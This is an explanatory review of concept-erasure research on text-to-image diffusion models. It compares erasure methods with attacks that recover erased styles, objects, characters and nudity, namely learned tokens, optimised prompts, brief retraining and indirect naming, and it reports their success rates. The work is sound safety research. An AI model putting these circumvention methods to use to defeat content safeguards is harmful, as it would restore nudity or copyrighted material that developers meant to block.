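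A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers carry their information into the noise-predicting network. At every step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. A technique called guidance then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = e(empty) + α × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

Suppose a prediction had only two numbers, with e(empty) = (2, 1) and e("Van Gogh") = (3, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (1, 0). With α = 7, the model uses (2, 1) + 7 × (1, 0) = (9, 1). The direction is computed like a steering vector, with the empty prompt as the contrast.

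Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, examined seven erasure methods from the first nine months of 2023. One of them, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), retrains the network so that its prediction for the name becomes

e(empty) − η × [e(name) − e(empty)]

where both predictions on the right come from the original model. With η = 1, the new prediction for "Van Gogh" is (1, 1), so guidance now pushes the picture away from the style. Another method, Ablating Concepts, copies the original model's response to a broader term, so that "Grumpy Cat" gets the response for "cat". Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly. All three use the name to specify what should change, and none of them directly changes what happens when a different input leads to the same picture.

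### Fitting a new token to pictures

A learned-token test looks for such an input. The researcher adds a new token to the erased model and fits its embedding to pictures of the concept, without changing the model's weights. She then prompts the model for "a painting in the style of" the new token. The token resembles the neologisms that researchers taught to language models, except that it is learned from pictures.

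Pham and colleagues tried this with ten everyday objects, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, and used an image classifier to check the results. The original model produced a recognisable object 77.9% of the time. The table gives the same percentage after erasure:

| Erasure method | Using the object's name | Using a learned token |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 |
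| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 |

The last two methods provide a check on the test. They change only how the model generates a picture, so the objects are certainly still in its weights, and the learned tokens brought accuracy back to about its original level. Accuracy recovered less with the other five methods, which change the weights. Those methods may have removed something from the weights or made it harder to find.

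For painting styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture matched five real works by the artist. The average rating was 1.31 for pictures made with the artist's name after erasure and 3.7 for pictures made with a learned token.

Pham and colleagues' figures include exceptions to their claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". After Forget-Me-Not, learned tokens for churches and English springer spaniels never succeeded, while the one for parachutes succeeded 93.4% of the time. They also found that the models on which the tokens failed sometimes produced poor images in general.

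### Whether a token finds the concept or teaches it

Because the token is fitted to pictures of the concept, it could be adding the concept to the model rather than locating one already there. Some results suggest this. Learned tokens for painting styles got higher ratings than the artists' names in the original model. For chain saws, a token learned under Safe Latent Diffusion succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the name in the original model. These tokens may carry information about the example pictures that the names don't.

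As a control, Pham and colleagues took tokens they had fitted on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased and gave them to the original model, where the tokens also produced the style. They infer that erasure had remapped the concept to new embeddings without removing it. A token that only exploited a quirk of an erased model would be unlikely to produce the same style in the original.

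But successful transfer can't show whether the erased model still had the style or the token's embedding supplied it. Suppose the embedding works like a description, such as "thick swirling brushstrokes in strong yellows and blues". Both models can draw brushstrokes and colours, so the description would work in both, even if the erased model had lost everything specific to Van Gogh.

A comparison with a model that never learned the concept would settle this, as in the relearning tests for language models. Pham and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, they trained one small model on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except zero. A learned token for zero worked worse in the second model. In the other experiment, they fitted tokens to film characters in Stable Diffusion. The tokens worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear often in a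 large public collection of training images, than for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who appear rarely or not at all.

Both experiments suggest that a token mostly relies on what the model has already learned. But Pham and colleagues show only sample pictures from them, not success rates, so we can't tell how much of each recovery rate in the table comes from information the token added. Measuring this for Van Gogh would require training a generator without his paintings or imitations of them, which would be expensive at the scale of Stable Diffusion.

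Transfer also sometimes fails. Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, tested an erasure that changed only the cross-attention layers. Tokens learned on the erased model produced images of celebrities in that model but not in the original. The researchers saw no such failure for other kinds of concept. They suspect that fitting a token rebuilds the target from what remains in the model about similar concepts. Alternatively, erasure may have moved the person to an embedding that means something else in the original. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the concept was gone.

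### Losing the route or losing the picture

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could stop drawing churches on request. In guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer guides the picture towards a church, but the model can still draw one from other inputs. In destruction-based removal, churches become unlikely whatever the input. The prompt may still guide the picture towards a church, but the model draws something similar instead.

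If a removal method only makes a model avoid a concept, other ways of eliciting the concept should still work. Lu and colleagues tested this with ten objects and three painting styles. They used learned tokens and prompts optimised to bring back the concept. They also had the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finish the picture. In another test, they added extra noise at every step so that the process could reach images it would normally miss.

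Four of their methods need a short introduction. Gradient ascent makes pictures of the concept less probable, as it does with texts in language models. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and erases them together, and RECE repeatedly finds and edits out such embeddings. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, and the last column is for objects that the method was meant to leave alone:

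| Method | Name | Learned token | Optimised prompt | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| ESD, network outside cross-attention | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
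| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

Every method looks successful when tested only with the concept's name. With a learned token, recovery ranges from 0.6% to 71.2% across methods. UCE and both versions of ESD fit the avoidance account, because the objects come back in every test that doesn't use the name. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal. One test isn't enough, because a method like RECE can resist optimised prompts fairly well but not learned tokens.

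Gradient ascent also damaged the model, which could make any test of recovery fail. If the damage had reduced recovery in the same proportion as it reduced success with other objects, UCE's 71.2% would have fallen to about 50%, far above 0.6%. A proportional reduction is therefore too small to explain the result, but the damage might still have prevented token fitting from working at all. A researcher could check this by using gradient ascent to remove churches from a model, then fitting a token for golf balls.

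Tests that supply part of a picture need the same control as tests with learned tokens, a model that was never trained on the concept. A model never trained on churches might still complete one from an outline of a tower and a pointed roof. The control matters even more for inpainting, in which Lu and colleagues blanked out the middle of a picture and had the model fill it in. The blank covered only 19% of the picture, and the classifier was given the whole picture, so it could often recognise the object from the part that was never blanked out. Its accuracy was 62 to 69% for every erasure method and 77.7% for the original model. Running the classifier on the pictures with the blank still in place would show how much of that accuracy came from what the erased models filled in.

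They also used CLIP to measure how closely the filled area alone matched a caption. The task-vector models scored 25.9, close to UCE's 26.9, although they had resisted learned tokens much better than UCE had. One task-vector model filled in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. It may have retained the painting or just continued the swirls around the blank.

In the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one most similar to the concept. If each picture independently had a 1% chance of showing a church, there would be a 21% chance that at least one of the 24 did. With more ordinary amounts of randomness, the concept appeared in about 14 to 21% of cases for ESD and UCE, and the extra noise raised this to 22 to 31%. If they didn't also select from 24 pictures this way in the ordinary tests, part of the increase comes from having more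 attempts.

Finally, they looked at what the models generated in place of the concept as erasure became stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to settle on one replacement, while ESD gave varied pictures, as the two accounts predict. This evidence is weaker because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. Ablating Concepts, for example, is designed to replace Grumpy Cat with ordinary cats.

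### Bringing a concept back by retraining

All of these tests leave the erased model's weights alone. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed them with brief retraining and measured whether ten objects came back. One procedure fine-tuned the model on example pictures. The other reversed the training that ESD uses to suppress a concept:

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After training on pictures | After reversed training |
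|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Each procedure took less than seven minutes in timing runs on one object. Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure suppressed the objects without eliminating them. They give the last figure in the table as 59.03% in their text, but the ten individual results average 48.8%.

This result matters for preventing misuse, because anyone with the weights could easily undo the erasure. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge had survived, because Liu and Zhang didn't retrain a model that had never learned the objects for comparison. People use the first procedure to teach a generator things it can't already know, such as what their own dog looks like.

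Reversed training has a similar problem. In Liu and Zhang's formula, the target predictions appear to come from the original model, although elsewhere they describe using signals within the erased model. The recovery after ESD fits the first reading better, because ESD trains a model to steer the picture away from a church when the prompt is "church", and strengthening that response would push the picture even further away. If the targets did come from the original model, the procedure copied its predictions back into the erased model.

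In some cases, the brief training on pictures must have done more than restore earlier abilities, unless the scores aren't comparable. After ESD, it raised the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio's style to 0.971, well above the original model's 0.226. It also lowered the score for golf balls after UCE, from 68.5% to 15.0%.

### Removing a region of meanings

If many embeddings can produce the same concept, a developer can try to erase all of them. Nguyen and colleagues fitted several embeddings to the same concept in the original model and found cosine similarities of 0.6 or more between them. Erasing one erased the others too. But when they fitted a new embedding on the erased model, the concept came back, and the new embedding's similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

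They then repeated the cycle of erasing a token and learning another. When they used STEREO's final stage to erase two of the tokens together, a newly learned token still succeeded 85.32% of the time. When they erased three, the rate fell to 3.21%. They therefore treat a concept as a region spanned by several embeddings. The name lies in one part of that region, which would explain why other embeddings can still produce the concept after the name is erased.

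Their method, Subspace Mapping (SuMa), maps this region onto a nearby one that the model should keep. For Grumpy Cat, that might be the region for cats in general. The table shows how often learned tokens brought the concept back, followed by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with real photographs. Lower FID values are better.

| Method | Van Gogh's style | Objects | Characters |
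|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86%, FID 17.0 | 84%, FID 17.0 | 97%, FID 17.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 79%, FID 18.0 | 78%, FID 19.3 | 97%, FID 18.4 |
| STEREO | 0%, FID 28.0 | 5%, FID 27.3 | 3%, FID 27.0 |
| SuMa | 5%, FID 17.2 | 12%, FID 18.3 | 17%, FID 22.3 |

SuMa achieves most of STEREO's resistance to attacks with much less loss of image quality. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as defeated if it succeeds less than 20% of the time, which is lenient for a copyrighted character. The learned-token attack for Mickey Mouse counts as defeated, though it still succeeded 19% of the time.

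Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also remove a range of embeddings. Their method, S-GRACE, searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and trains the text encoder to give them a different but related meaning. It also keeps the encoder's output the same for phrases that a language model suggests. In a test with 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style, neither the ordinary prompts nor three kinds of optimised prompt produced the style. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. FID was 13.87, compared with 14.05 for the original model in the same test. For churches, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time, and FID was 15.97.

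Learned tokens were much harder to resist. Yin and colleagues tested them only on nudity, where the tokens succeeded 59.86% of the time against S-GRACE and 5.63% against STEREO. The researchers think their quick search misses embeddings that a longer one would find. S-GRACE's design also makes recovery likely, because it changes only the text encoder. The image-generating network is unchanged, so whatever it had learned about Van Gogh's brushwork is still there, and putting the original text encoder back would restore the original model. S-GRACE covers far more ways of asking for a concept than its name alone, but it is still avoidance in Lu and colleagues' terms.

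A third method, *AEGIS* (2026), does change the drawing network. Li, Li and colleagues observed that erasing a word can leave its synonyms able to produce the concept, especially when the word isn't typical of the concept as a whole. During training, their method keeps updating an embedding meant to represent the centre of the concept, and uses it to determine what to train the model away from. It also limits changes to the weights, so it needs no separate set of texts or pictures to preserve the model's other abilities.

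Three kinds of optimised prompt recovered nudity from a model treated with AEGIS 12.06%, 8.45% and 3.52% of the time. The treated model's FID was 17.43, compared with 16.7 for the original. With SalUn, the attacks succeeded 19.86%, 11.27% and 7.04% of the time, and FID was much worse, at 33.62. For Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues report reductions in attack success of 12 and 18 percentage points in their results, but about 24 in their introduction. None of the three attacks used a learned token, so these figures don't show whether AEGIS would resist one better than S-GRACE.

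Figures from different papers are hard to compare. In tests of STEREO's removal of nudity, the same kind of optimised prompt succeeded 30.99% of the time for Yin and colleagues and 14.08% of the time for Li and colleagues.

### Asking for Snoopy without his name

As with language models, a researcher can also ask for the concept without naming it, which requires no optimisation. If a model no longer draws Snoopy when asked for him by name, she could ask for "Charlie Brown's dog", a prompt that a filter on the name would miss.

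If Snoopy disappeared under both prompts, the erasure would have reached beyond his name, but it might also have been too broad. He would also disappear if the model had lost all cartoon dogs or everything from the *Peanuts* comics, or if it could no longer draw well. Asking for Scooby-Doo and for Charlie Brown himself would help distinguish these cases.

Li and colleagues report a related result for nudity. After erasure with ESD, ordinary prompts that had always produced nude pictures in the original model still did so 20.42% of the time. Pham and colleagues note that the collection these prompts come from doesn't always use words for nudity. When Li and colleagues combined ESD with the continually updated embedding from AEGIS, the figure fell to 6.38%.

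### The cost of thorough removal

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the methods that best resisted learned tokens also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other objects. Models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO drew other objects correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE. Nguyen and colleagues' results show the same trade-off within a single method, SuMa. When they chose a replacement region very close to the characters they were erasing, learned tokens succeeded 83% of the time and FID was 17.74. With a more distant region, success fell to 17%, but image quality worsened, with FID rising to 22.34.

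Resistance to attack cannot be interpreted without measuring what the model can still draw. When Yin and colleagues switched off the part of S-GRACE that protects other concepts, optimised prompts never recovered the erased concept. But FID worsened from 15.01 to 87.27, because the model could no longer draw coherent pictures of anything.

FID on ordinary captions can also miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. A model that could no longer draw any cat except Garfield might still score well on captions about kitchens and buses. When Nguyen and colleagues used an earlier method to turn Grumpy Cat into a grumpy dog, other cats became dogs too. The informative test would be to generate other trucks after erasing garbage trucks, or other cartoon mice after erasing Mickey Mouse.

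Some of this damage may be unavoidable. If a model can draw swirling brushstrokes, cypress trees and a bright night sky, a learned token might combine them into something close to *The Starry Night*. Preventing that for every input could mean removing abilities that the model needs for other paintings. It may be easier to block a combination only when people ask for it in words. Yin and colleagues erased "Mickey Mouse standing in front of Cinderella Castle" and show pictures in which the model still draws Mickey and the castle separately.

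A developer also has to decide which related concepts to remove along with the target. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect Edvard Munch's, and vice versa. A developer answering a complaint about copies of particular paintings would want to keep Munch's style, while one trying to remove expressive brushwork in general would consider the removal a failure if Munch's style survived. The name "Van Gogh" could mean either target, and current methods can't control the boundary of what they erase precisely enough to guarantee either result.
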